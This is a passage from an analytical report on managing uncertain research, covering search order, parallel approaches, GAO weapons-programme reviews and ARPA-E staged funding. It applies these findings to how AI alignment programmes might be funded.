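The gain from choosing the right order is small, though. It is 2 out of 47 here, and in Weitzman's own example of two competing technologies, the better order is worth 56.3 and the worse one 55.9. Leaving out a project lowers the manager's average far more, to 30 without B and 20 without A.

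### What a deadline changes

The argument for starting with B depends on having time for A afterwards. If there is time for only one project, the manager should choose A, because it is worth 30 and B is worth 20. Weitzman says a binding deadline works rather like a limit on the number of boxes, and moves the best policy towards less risky projects.

A deadline with an uncertain date has a similar effect on long projects. Weitzman notes that his formula can also cover a project that may end in a catastrophic accident, wiping out every reward and stopping the search. Suppose B carries such a risk and A doesn't. Once the risk exceeds one in six, B's reservation value drops below 60 and A should go first. An alignment programme faces a similar risk if dangerous AI systems might arrive before a long project is finished.

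The manager could also run A and B at the same time, paying for both and keeping the better result, for an average of 45. That is only 2 less than the best sequence and 15 more than she would get by choosing one project. When a deadline rules out a sequence, parallel work recovers nearly all of the lost value, as long as there are enough people to do it.

Between these extremes, a manager can start approaches in waves and stop as soon as one works. Scherer describes a case in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the manager wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods if none has yet succeeded. In other calculations, where each trial had a 1% chance, spreading the trials over two periods instead of one raised the expected profit substantially, but spreading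 them over three or four added little more. In one version, the average time to finish rose from 1 year with one wave to 1.42 years with two and 1.92 with four.

Scherer assumed in those calculations that nobody learns from the failures. Waiting becomes more attractive if early failures help the manager choose later projects, while parallel work becomes more attractive if teams working at the same time can learn from one another.

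Weitzman's rule assumes that projects' results are independent, and it does not cover projects that the manager can abandon halfway. Weitzman thought it plausible that, when results are related, a manager should favour a project whose outcome reveals something about the others, but he could not turn this into a simple rule. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, later showed that exploring projects in order of reservation value is still best for many kinds of learning during the search.

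*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets the searcher take a box without opening it, which saves the inspection cost but risks disappointment. An AI company makes this choice when it relies on a safety method that it hasn't fully tested. Having this option can change both the order in which the searcher opens boxes and when she stops. The model also makes a more basic assumption that is harder to justify in alignment, that Pandora knows what she has found once she opens a box.

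### Parallel approaches or trial and error?

All of these calculations start from a list of approaches with known odds. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) uses computer simulations of projects to compare parallel approaches with trial-and-error learning when the team doesn't know everything that matters.

Their simulation treats a project as a search over a landscape, where each point is a possible version of the project and its height is the payoff. A team starts somewhere, tries small changes and keeps those that raise the payoff, until no small change helps. If the parts of the project hardly affect one another, the landscape has one peak and any team will find it. The more the parts affect one another, the more peaks there are, and a team can get stuck on a low one when there are much higher peaks elsewhere.

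Parallel approaches work well when all the relevant factors are known. Several teams start from different points, and the manager keeps the best solution. More teams are worthwhile when the problem has more local optima, which are solutions that small changes can't improve even though better ones may exist elsewhere. This result was already established in computer science.

Under unforeseeable uncertainty, the team's understanding of the problem is wrong because it leaves out some factors. Loch, Solt and Bailey (2006) point out in *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture* that the team in effect treats the missing factors as fixed, usually at the wrong values.

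The damage this does depends on complexity. Suppose three designs score 60, 50 and 40 in the laboratory. If a hidden factor takes 20 points off every design, the ranking stays the same and the manager still picks the best one. If the hidden factor interacts with the details of each design, the real scores might be 10, 45 and 30, and the manager has picked the worst. Testing a fourth or fifth design would add another laboratory score but hardly any information about real performance. Sommer and Loch found that the best number of parallel trials can therefore fall as complexity grows, the reverse of the established result.

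A team that learns by trial and error can correct its map on the way, but because it follows one path it can still finish on a low hill. Which strategy wins depends largely on the tests available before the manager has to choose. If the team cannot run trials in a realistic setting, Sommer and Loch found that learning is better. If the manager can keep all the candidates going until realistic tests bring out the hidden factors, parallel approaches become attractive again, because the manager is now comparing real payoffs. Loch and colleagues summarise the predictions in a grid:

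| | Little unforeseeable uncertainty | Much unforeseeable uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Planning and risk management | Trial-and-error learning |
| High complexity | Parallel approaches | Parallel approaches, with the choice delayed until the unknowns have emerged |

The bottom right cell is the hardest case and probably the one most like alignment research. De Meyer and colleagues suggest that if the choice cannot wait, a team may have to learn enough to reach "at least somewhat stable ground" before it tries several approaches at once. A funder following this advice would pay to find out what the tests miss before paying ten teams to compete on them.

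The simple formula for parallel work assumes that the manager will recognise an approach that works. Suppose instead that she relies on a test that passes every good approach but also one bad approach in five, and that she picks at random among those that pass. Each approach again has an independent 10% chance of being good. With ten approaches, she ends up with a good one 34% of the time, and adding more approaches never raises that above 36%. If the test passed only one bad approach in ten, she would end up with a good one 46% of the time with ten approaches. Beyond the first several approaches, improving the test raises her chance of success more than adding approaches does.

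### Choosing and running the mix

Cost sometimes determines how many approaches to pursue at once. The television channel MTV could run parallel trials cheaply by trying out programmes on air. When parallel trials and learning are both expensive, De Meyer and colleagues recommend careful planning instead. A prototype airliner, for example, costs so much that Boeing later sold the first 777 it flew.

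Parallel teams also need a reason to help one another. De Meyer and colleagues imagine seven search parties looking for a nuclear bomb in the jungle of Laos after a plane crash. If each party cares only about being the one to find it, the parties may hide what they know. The researchers suggest that teams share rewards and results and agree on criteria for stopping a project. However, teams that read one another's results can also pick up one another's assumptions, which makes them more likely to fail together.

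A programme can use different strategies for different parts of its work. Loch and colleagues propose dividing a venture into sub-problems and asking how much the team knows about each. One of the three, the investor Elaine Bailey, did this in 2003 when she took over Escend Technologies, a failing software company. She identified ten areas. Most, such as high spending and an inactive sales team, had fairly clear remedies, which she planned in the usual way. She knew least about what customers needed and whether the industry was ready for the product, so she spent three weeks interviewing customers, analysts and other investors before deciding that the market existed. The company then raised another $7 million.

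This is a single case, told partly by the manager involved. Any investor could have put "Will customers buy it?" on a risk list, so it is a mild example of unforeseeable uncertainty. Still, the method takes few resources and suits a research programme in which only some parts are routine engineering.

### Start-ups in Shanghai

Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, tested the predictions on 58 start-ups in Shanghai. Loch and colleagues describe the method in an earlier account, where they give the number of firms as 65. Each firm completed a ten-page questionnaire and a two-hour interview. The researchers measured how much unforeseeable uncertainty and complexity the firm had faced, how far it had used planning, learning and parallel trials, and how successful it had been. They then examined whether the link between strategy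 and success depended on the level of uncertainty and complexity.

Sommer and colleagues found that planning was enough when uncertainty and complexity were both low. Trial-and-error learning had the highest potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. When complexity was high as well, parallel trials did better, provided the firm could wait to choose until it could assess how each candidate performed in the market.

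Those results match three cells of the grid. The study's abstract reports no best approach for the fourth, where complexity is high but the firm knows the important factors. The theoretical case for parallel trials is strongest in this cell because it rests on the established result in computer science. In 2006 Loch and colleagues had written that the Shanghai data supported the predictions, without mentioning an exception. With only 58 firms across four cells, an average of fewer than 15 per cell, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The gap therefore doesn't refute the model, but it means that these firms provide no clear support for parallel trials in the cell where the argument for them is strongest.

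The study is still one of the few to test this theory on a sample of real ventures. Its main weakness is that the researchers took their measurements after the fact. A founder who knows how things turned out may remember the market as more predictable, or less, than it seemed at the time. The firms also chose their own strategies, so better management in general may explain some of the results.

Applying these findings to alignment is even harder. A start-up that keeps several products going will eventually learn from its customers which one sells. To get equivalent evidence, an alignment programme would have to test each method on AI systems more capable than any the programme has worked with, and have the results before anyone relied on the method.

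## What happens when a weapons programme commits before its technology is ready?

After choosing an approach, a manager must decide how much she needs to know before committing to it on a large scale. Groves took his methods straight to full-scale plants because he valued time more than money. The US Defense Department faces a similar decision whenever it starts a new weapon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has reviewed the department's costliest programmes every year since 2003, so there is a long record of what happened to those that committed early.

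### Technology readiness levels

GAO describes how far a technology has come by its technology readiness level, on a nine-step scale that NASA introduced. A technology moves up the scale as engineers show it working in a more complete form and in more realistic conditions. A new heat sensor for a fighter aircraft might progress like this:

| Level | Progress of the sensor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physicists observe that a material reacts to faint heat |
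| 2 | Engineers propose a sensor that uses the effect |
| 3 | A sample of the material detects heat on a laboratory bench |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in the laboratory |
| 5 | Better versions of the parts work in a chamber that imitates the cold and vibration of flight |
| 6 | A prototype close to the final sensor works in similar conditions |
| 7 | The prototype works on an aircraft in flight |
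| 8 | The finished sensor passes its tests on the fighter |
| 9 | Squadrons use it successfully on missions |

In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a technology counts as mature enough for product development at technology readiness level 7. GAO accepts level 6 for satellites, because engineers can't easily test a prototype in space. The scale rates technologies one at a time, so it can miss problems between them. A sensor and a radar may each reach level 7 and still interfere with each other on the same aircraft.

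GAO's traditional rule is that a programme should gain certain knowledge before each large commitment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) sets out what managers should have done at three points:

- Before full development starts, they should have shown every critical technology working in a realistic environment and completed a preliminary design review, which checks whether the proposed design can meet the requirements.
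- By the critical design review, partway through development, they should have released at least 90% of the design drawings and tested a prototype of the whole system.
- Before production, they should have shown that the manufacturing processes are under control and tested a production-quality prototype in its intended environment.

The reasoning is that mistakes get more expensive to correct as a programme advances. If engineers discover during bench testing that an aircraft's heat sensor needs twice the expected power, a few of them lose a few weeks. If other teams have already designed the aircraft's wiring and cooling around the sensor, they have to redo their work too. Once the factory is running, somebody also has to change the tooling and repair the finished aircraft.

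GAO's *Best Practices* found that programme managers sometimes took on immature technologies because the performance requirements were inflexible. They could then only hope that the technologies would mature, and the pressures of product development made that harder.

### Does early knowledge reduce cost growth?

In 2019 GAO's auditors compared 17 programmes that had reached production. Those that had shown all their critical technologies close to final form before development, roughly level 6, had significantly lower cost and schedule growth than those that had not. The next year's review, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020), gave figures for three practices that had a statistically significant link with results:

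| Practice | Unit cost growth with it | Without it | Schedule growth with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before development | −13.1% | 33.6% | 11.6% | 46.3% |
| 90% of drawings released by the critical design review | −5.5% | 45.1% | 10.3% | 50.3% |
| Whole-system prototype tested by the critical design review | – | – | 13.3% | 43.2% |

(GAO's summary prints the 5.5% without a minus sign, but the difference of 50.6 points beside it requires one.)

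These differences are large, but the sample was probably small, and technology maturity is missing from the 2020 list. With 17 programmes, one or two unusual cases can determine whether a practice looks significant. The auditors also tested eight practices against both cost and schedule, and sixteen comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce nearly one false positive on average. GAO called the 2019 analysis exploratory and described the 2020 result as a correlation.

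Easier programmes also start more mature, and a much larger sample would not fix that problem. A team updating an existing truck can finish its drawings early because it already has most of them, and it would probably have kept to its budget anyway. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that 21% of programmes in the Pentagon's 2008 portfolio seemed to be on track. These programmes received just under 9% of the money, had shorter development cycles and were markedly newer, so they had also had less time to go wrong. Inflexible requirements could also distort the comparison, by both pushing managers towards immature technology and making every later problem harder to solve.

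Starting with immature technology is therefore a good warning sign of cost growth. The figures don't show that a particular programme would have avoided 40 or 50 percentage points of cost growth by waiting, because nobody knows how that programme would have gone with a later start.

### Rapid programmes that were not rapid

Congress created a faster route, now called the middle tier of acquisition, for some programmes. These programmes skip much of the usual process and are supposed to produce a working prototype or start fielding a system within five years. From 2018 to 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined entered this route with immature technologies, some at only level 3 or 4. GAO also looked at eight programmes still on the route in 2026, and seven had technologies that needed further development.

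The programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber began on the rapid route, and the Air Force now expects the first usable aircraft 14 years after the start. The Army placed its XM30 combat vehicle on the same route, identified the vehicle's critical technologies only seven years later, and then found several immature. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. However, the F-15EX updates a fighter that first flew in 1972, so it also illustrates the problem with GAO's comparisons.

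Results are similar across the largest conventional programmes. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), the average time to a first usable version was almost 12 years, and by 2026 it was just over 12. Such small changes mean little, partly because the set of programmes also changes. Levine makes the same objection in *Annual Weapons Acquisition Assessment* to GAO's cost figures, which don't adjust for the changing mix. The average time is probably an underestimate, because six programmes had no new delivery date to include, and most of those were making new plans after long delays.

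### Building before the design is finished

Concurrency means starting production before testing ends. The best-known example is the F-35 fighter, which entered production years before its testing finished. The overlap began even earlier for the Navy's Constellation frigate, which was under construction while its design was still changing. GAO warned that the design was unstable and recommended that the Navy consider finishing it before starting the second ship. The Navy had planned to buy 20 frigates, but in November 2025, after more than five years of development and billions of dollars of spending, the Navy secretary cut the programme to two. By March 2026 those two were also under review, and officials planned to spend $2.0 billion on finding other work for the shipyard and on keeping and training its workers.

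Concurrency can still be a sensible gamble. Suppose, to simplify, that a factory can build four aircraft a month while testing continues, and that the tests have an even chance of revealing a fault that would cost $10 million per aircraft to repair. Each month of early production adds 4 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $20 million, to the expected repair bill. If having the fleet a month sooner is worth more than that, the Air Force should start building. The length of the tests doesn't affect the answer, because longer tests increase the time saved and the number of aircraft to repair in the same proportion.

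The answer changes if nobody can repair the fault. If each aircraft costs $80 million and the fault makes it useless, the expected loss rises to $160 million a month. Building one aircraft a month instead of four cuts the expected loss to $40 million, though the fleet then grows more slowly. Immature technology raises both the chance of a fault and the chance that repairing it will require major design changes.

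### Asking for a product or asking for ideas

If rigid requirements push programmes towards immature technology, a buyer could instead ask firms what they can offer. The US Air Force tried this in its part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives small firms contracts for early research. Its conventional topics were very specific, such as replacing the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open topics, which let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

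In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) used the cut-off scores for awards as a natural experiment. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the available money determined how many proposals won. The researchers compared winners with losers in the same competition, giving more weight to firms near the cut-off. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards before. They followed the firms until January 2023.

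| Effect of winning on the chance of | Open topic | Conventional topic |
|---|---|---|
| A Defense Department contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No significant effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weak evidence |
| A highly original patent | +7 points | No significant effect |
| More awards from the same programme | No significant effect | Positive, weak evidence |

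The open awards did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months of work compared with $150,000 for nine months under the conventional awards. Open topics attracted younger firms and more venture-backed firms, so the researchers checked whether the type of firm explained the difference. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic before trying an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of an outside defence contract by about 15 percentage points. The researchers also used the variety of proposals to measure how loosely each conventional topic was specified. Winning had a better effect on patents in looser topics than in tightly specified ones.

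This is much stronger evidence than GAO's comparisons, though it covers small early contracts, not whole weapons. The estimates are imprecise, and a firm's later defence contract may not involve the technology it originally proposed. The researchers count such a contract as adoption by the military because the technology can't enter service without one, but many contracts never lead to a working system.

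The result also fits GAO's advice better than it may seem. Howell and colleagues think open topics work partly because firms can adapt something they are already developing for private customers. The Air Force then gets a technology that is already partly developed, and changes its request to match. This works less well for something like a nuclear submarine, which has no civilian market. Alignment funders can also benefit from ideas they wouldn't have thought to request, though they have no comparable market to show which ones are useful.

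National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) was more cautious about open topics. It recommended that Congress allow them but stop requiring them, because smaller agencies struggle to process so many varied proposals. The reviewers also found that firms with many awards were more likely to contribute to defence supply, which seems to conflict with the worry that conventional topics create firms that live on research awards. Both findings could be true. Capable firms win often, so comparing frequent and occasional winners partly measures ability, while Howell and colleagues estimated the effect of a first award on a firm. Open topics are now widely used. According to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), they accounted for about half of the awards in fiscal year 2023 across all the agencies involved, worth some $2.2 billion.

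### Giving managers a portfolio

The Pentagon is now trying to make its larger programmes more flexible as well. An executive order in April 2025 called for faster and more flexible buying. In November the department published a strategy that moves management from individual programmes to portfolios, which are groups of systems that together provide a military capability. The manager of a single weapon has a strong incentive to defend it when its technology stalls, while a manager with authority over a portfolio can drop it and spend the money on another way of doing the same job. Congress supported the change in its defence law for 2026.

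There are no results from these reforms yet. In July 2026 GAO still assessed the programmes one by one, and said it expected to judge whole portfolios later. Early results could also mislead, because a programme that takes 12 years to deliver anything can appear to be on track for a long time. Programmes begun after an earlier set of reforms in 2010 looked better at first, but by 2019 GAO found that their costs were growing too.

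### When is it worth waiting?

An obvious objection to GAO's position is that waiting for mature technology takes time, and an enemy may act in the meantime. The problem the programme was meant to solve may also have changed by the time the technology is ready. Ceylan and Ford (2002) point out in *Using Options to Manage Dynamic Uncertainty in Acquisition Projects* that conditions can change so much during a long project that the best plan at the start becomes obsolete.

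GAO has partly accepted this. According to slides on its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, GAO's older criteria put capability and cost first and assumed step-by-step development, while its newer ones put schedule first and favour repeated cycles of design and testing. GAO now recommends that a programme leave out immature technologies, develop them separately and deliver a minimum viable product, which is a first version with just enough capability to be useful. The Navy did much the same when it accepted a shorter range for the first Polaris missile. In 2026, only 16 of 48 programmes told GAO that they had built or were planning a first version that fully met its criteria.

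That compromise works when the product is useful without the missing technology. Groves couldn't use it because a bomb is useless without fissile material. In such a case, early commitment makes sense if delay would be very damaging, testing will reveal faults in time, and engineers can repair them or switch to another approach. Waiting makes more sense if a fault would ruin everything already built, or if a few more months of cheap testing would settle the question. In intermediate cases, a manager can commit but keep the option to withdraw. Ceylan and Ford give the example of a contract that lets the government withdraw if a critical technology fails, though they warn that such flexibility is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed its cost.

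Alignment programmes make two kinds of commitment that should be judged differently. Expanding research on an unproven method mainly risks money and researchers' time, and a funder can stop, so Groves's reasoning often applies. Relying on an unproven method to keep a powerful AI system safe is more like deploying a fleet of aircraft that may have a fault nobody can repair, so GAO's caution fits much better. But alignment programmes may be unable to meet GAO's standard of a test in realistic conditions. Satellite engineers can imitate much of space on the ground, but nobody can yet do the same for future AI systems.

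## Does releasing research money in stages improve results?

A real option is a manager's right, but not obligation, to expand, change or abandon a project after committing to it. Funders create real options through staged commitment, in which they release money or authority in steps and each step depends on the results of the last.

### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose a research project costs 100, has a 20% chance of success and pays 400 if it succeeds. It returns 80 on average, a loss of 20, so a manager who can decide only once should turn it down.

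Now suppose she can spend the first 10 on a test that passes 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and spend the other 90 only after a pass. Out of 100 such projects, 20 are good and 80 are bad, and 16 of each pass. She pays 1,000 for the tests and 2,880 to finish the 32 projects, and the 16 good ones return 6,400. That leaves a gain of 2,520, or an average of 25.2 per project.

The projects are no better than before. The manager gains because she avoids spending 90 on each of the 68 projects that fail the test, even though 4 of them were good. Even a fairly poor test can pay for itself. A test that passes 80% of good projects can pass up to 55% of bad ones before she loses money on average.

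If the test is uninformative, a project that passes still has a 20% chance of success. Finishing it would cost 90 for an average return of 80, so the right choice is to stop and lose the 10 already spent.

The test also becomes useless if the prize is large enough, because the manager should finish the project whatever the result. A project that fails the original test has about a 6% chance of being good, and finishing it would cost 90. The average return would be about 24 with a prize of 400, but about 118 with a prize of 2,000. A funder who thinks a solution to alignment would be worth an enormous amount should therefore be slow to drop a project because of one weak test, unless the money could do more good elsewhere. Usually it could, so the funder should compare the project with the next one on the list.

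The example assumes that the manager knows how often the test is wrong, that she actually stops after a failure, and that researchers work the same way whether or not they face a test. Each assumption can fail in practice.

### How ARPA-E manages its projects

The best records of staged research funding come from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy. Congress modelled it on DARPA, the defence research agency, and told it to support energy technologies too uncertain for industry to develop alone. ARPA-E made its first awards in fiscal year 2010 and had put about $2.8 billion into nearly 1,200 projects by May 2021, according to Canary Media's *ARPA-E's new focus*.

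Most public funders make a grant and then leave the researchers alone. ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as programme directors, usually for three years, who meet each team at least once a quarter and can change a project's milestones, budget or end date, or recommend ending it. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why and may lower, postpone or drop the target. The director may also make later milestones harder if a team is meeting them easily.

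Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed ARPA-E's internal records for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The average award was $2.3 million, and projects were planned to last from six months to four years. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its end date moved half a year later. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with changed milestones was probably higher, because the database often omitted new targets or dates for existing milestones.

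ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 projects early, just under 6%. Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* gives a similar earlier count from the agency's acting director, 18 of 362. The manager in the worked example stopped 68 projects in 100. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because ARPA-E's first stage was a full award rather than a cheap test, but one might expect an agency set up to take big risks to stop a larger share of its projects.

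Programme directors also rated each project every quarter. Green meant that it was on track, yellow that it had missed milestones but could recover, and red that it had missed critical ones and might not recover. They gave green in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The ratings changed from one quarter to the next like this:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
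|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of projects rated red had a better rating three months later, so stopping projects at their first red rating would have ended some that were about to recover. ARPA-E did not do this, and a few projects that were rated red for several quarters in a row went on to finish. Some ratings may have improved without the project improving, since the person who rated the project could also change its milestones.

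Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, treated the directors' powers as real options to abandon, shrink or expand a project. They found that staff changed projects often, especially the timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that had lost time or money were less likely to produce research outputs in the short term than projects that ended up about the same size without being cut. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would tend to produce less than one budgeted at $2 million from the start.

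Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that active management reduces risk across the portfolio and can make public research money more productive. On their reading, the directors spotted weak projects and limited the losses. But cutting a project could also cause it to produce less. A team that planned for three years and gets two may lose staff, or may have spent its first year building equipment for experiments it never runs.

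To separate these explanations, the agency would need a control group of poorly rated projects that it left alone, preferably chosen at random. It has none, and the National Academies' committee thought one would be extremely difficult to create. The agency can't use a natural experiment instead, because directors follow their own judgement rather than a cut-off score like the one in the Air Force's awards. The records show that staff used their options, mostly on struggling projects, but not how much better or worse the portfolio would have done if staff had sent the money and waited.

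### ARPA-E's start-ups

Comparisons with outside firms have a related problem. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compares 25 start-ups that received awards in 2010 with other firms in a sample of 1,287 young American clean-technology firms. After adjustment for age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, the ARPA-E firms filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms. In a more closely matched sample, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 3.2 times.

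The ARPA-E firms were not significantly more likely than similar firms to survive until 2019, be bought or sell shares to the public, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital. But the estimate for venture capital was so imprecise that the true figure could be anything from 0.7 to 5.1 times that of similar firms. With only 25 firms, the study could have missed a large benefit.

The patent result is also hard to interpret. Start-ups funded by another office of the same department showed no patent advantage, so public money alone probably doesn't explain the advantage of ARPA-E's firms. But ARPA-E's staff may simply have picked more inventive firms, and Goldstein and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. The agency also celebrates patents, which gave its firms a reason to file more. Norman Augustine, who chaired the report that led to the agency's creation, told Physics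 Today that some organisations file four or five patents where one would do, to look better to a funder. *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, the magazine's 2020 article, also reports the agency's complaint that the study left out companies that grew out of university projects the agency had funded. One of them, the battery firm QuantumScape, was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion, as much as ARPA-E had spent in total by then.

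That objection reflects a general difficulty in judging such agencies. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that a single success can justify many failures, and that such successes are too rare to measure in the time politicians allow. An average over 25 firms is weak evidence about an agency looking for one breakthrough in a thousand attempts.

Even a perfect comparison between ARPA-E firms and others would not isolate the effect of staging, because the agency also chooses projects in an unusual way. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) found that ARPA-E prefers proposals that experts disagree about. The agency also gives its teams commercial advice, which other funders may not.

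### Long funding for biologists

Some evidence suggests that researchers do better when they are judged less often. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with biologists who relied mainly on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funds scientists rather than projects. It supports them for five years at a time, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. NIH grants are typically shorter, commit the scientist to a stated plan, and are hard to renew after a failure.

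The researchers could not assign scientists to funders at random, so they compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records looked most like those of the HHMI group, and measured how each group's output changed over time. After appointment, the HHMI investigators published roughly 40% more articles than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more articles that were cited less than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

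HHMI investigators also received prestige and generous funding, both of which attract good students and collaborators. HHMI's judges may have seen promise that didn't yet show in a publication record. The study therefore supports the programme as a whole but doesn't show how much patient funding contributed.

Azoulay and colleagues compared two kinds of staging, and the more patient kind produced better results, so their study is not evidence against staging itself. HHMI, the more patient funder, reviews its investigators and does not renew all of them. But its stages are long, it judges the scientist's work as a whole, and it gives people who lose their appointment a couple of years of reduced funding while they look for other support.

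### A lemonade stand

In Manso's earlier mathematical model, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this idea in laboratory experiments with 379 people, whom they randomly assigned to different pay schemes.

In the main experiment, each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

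One group received a fixed wage, a second received half of all their profits, and a third received half of their profits from the last ten periods only. Two more groups were paid like the third, but the game ended early for participants whose profits in the first ten periods were below 800 francs, the experiment's currency. In one of these two groups, those participants received 250 francs as compensation.

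| Pay scheme | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | At the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of later profits | 82% | 80% |
| Half of later profits, with a gate | 47% | 45% |
| Half of later profits, with a gate and compensation | 59% | 65% |

The last column leaves out people whose game ended early, who made up 18% of the group with a plain gate and 27% of the group with compensation.

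Adding the gate cut exploration in the early periods from 82% to 47%, although most participants passed it, by staying in the business district. Ederer and Manso set the threshold low enough to reach without exploring, and they say that the harmful effect depends on this choice. The gate measured profit at a stage when participants most needed to produce information. Compensation restored some exploration, presumably because participants lost less by failing the gate.

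The people on a fixed wage also had nothing to lose by exploring, but they explored less systematically. They spent less time on their decisions and kept poorer records than the people who would later earn a share of profits. Tolerating failure worked best when people also had a reason to care about the final result.

This is the strongest evidence here that a gate can change how people work, because the researchers assigned the schemes at random. It is also the furthest from real research. Sessions lasted about an hour, participants earned $24 on average, and the researchers designed the task so that exploring would pay. If the business district had been the best location, the gate would have saved people from wasting their time. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang and two colleagues, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the experiment with at least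 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the replication as ongoing in March 2026.

### Carrying on after bad news

The option to stop a project has no value if the manager never uses it. In the worked example, a manager who finishes every project regardless of the test loses 20 on average, the same as with no test. If she stops after only half of the failed tests, she gains 2.6 on average, compared with 25.2 if she stops after all of them.

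Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students divided a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. When somebody else had made the same choice, students gave the struggling division about $9 million. People seem to put in more money partly to justify their earlier choices.

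An obvious remedy is to let someone else decide whether to continue. ARPA-E does this almost by accident, because directors leave after a few years and 70% of projects had at least one change of director. If directors protect projects they chose, their replacements should be more willing to stop them. The National Academies report found no significant link between a change of director and early termination, but this is weak evidence either way because there were only 25 terminations.

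Extensions averaging half a year are similarly hard to interpret. The records don't show whether an extension gave a promising team the time it needed or put off an awkward decision.

### When no result counts as failure

The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in 2004 that much exploratory research doesn't qualify as a real option. Someone who holds an option to buy shares can look up the price, and the option expires on a fixed date. But a research team can respond to a bad result by changing its method or finding a new use for what it has, and the failure of one method doesn't prove that the next will fail. The team may never have clear evidence that it should stop, so a manager who expected to lose only the cost of the first stage may end up paying for many more.

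Suppose a team promises a tool that detects when an AI model is being deceptive. The tool works on small models but not on large ones, so the team proposes using it to study small models. When those studies reveal little, the team suggests that the software would help other researchers. Each step is reasonable, and some excellent discoveries began this way. But the funder has paid three times for something she might never have chosen at the start. Investors in the start-up IhrPreis.de had a similar experience.

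Adner and Levinthal argue that fixing this involves a trade-off. A funder can set the goal and stopping rule in advance and enforce them, which makes it possible to stop a project but gives up unexpected opportunities, or she can let the goal change and accept that stopping will be hard. ARPA-E's habit of rewriting milestones is sensible if the team has learned something that makes the old target pointless. But a green rating then shows only that the project is meeting its current milestones, which may be easier than the original ones.

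### Gates that are too strict

Firm gates create the opposite problem. In a 2008 study, Rajesh Sethi and Zafar Iqbal surveyed companies about their new products. Where companies enforced their gate criteria strictly, projects became less flexible and teams more often failed to learn from their findings, which hurt sales of novel products. A team that has to meet a specification at the next gate has little reason to report that the specification is wrong. The study relied on managers' accounts of their own projects, so it shares weaknesses with the Shanghai start-up survey, but the lemonade experiment is separate evidence that people explore less when they face a gate.

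After Tony Tether became its director in 2001, DARPA made more use of dated go/no-go milestones, ending a project if the team missed them. According to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, the share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers halved in those years, while its total funding stayed constant. The milestones may have contributed, but Tether was also moving the agency towards technology that the military could use sooner, which would have reduced the universities' share anyway.

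Strict gates can also make an agency's success rate look better while its overall results get worse. Suppose the manager in the worked example switches to a tougher test, which passes only 5% of bad projects but also only 40% of good ones. Two-thirds of the projects she finishes now succeed, up from half, but her average gain falls from 25.2 to 11.2 because she rejects 12 of every 20 good projects.

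### When to use stages for exploratory work

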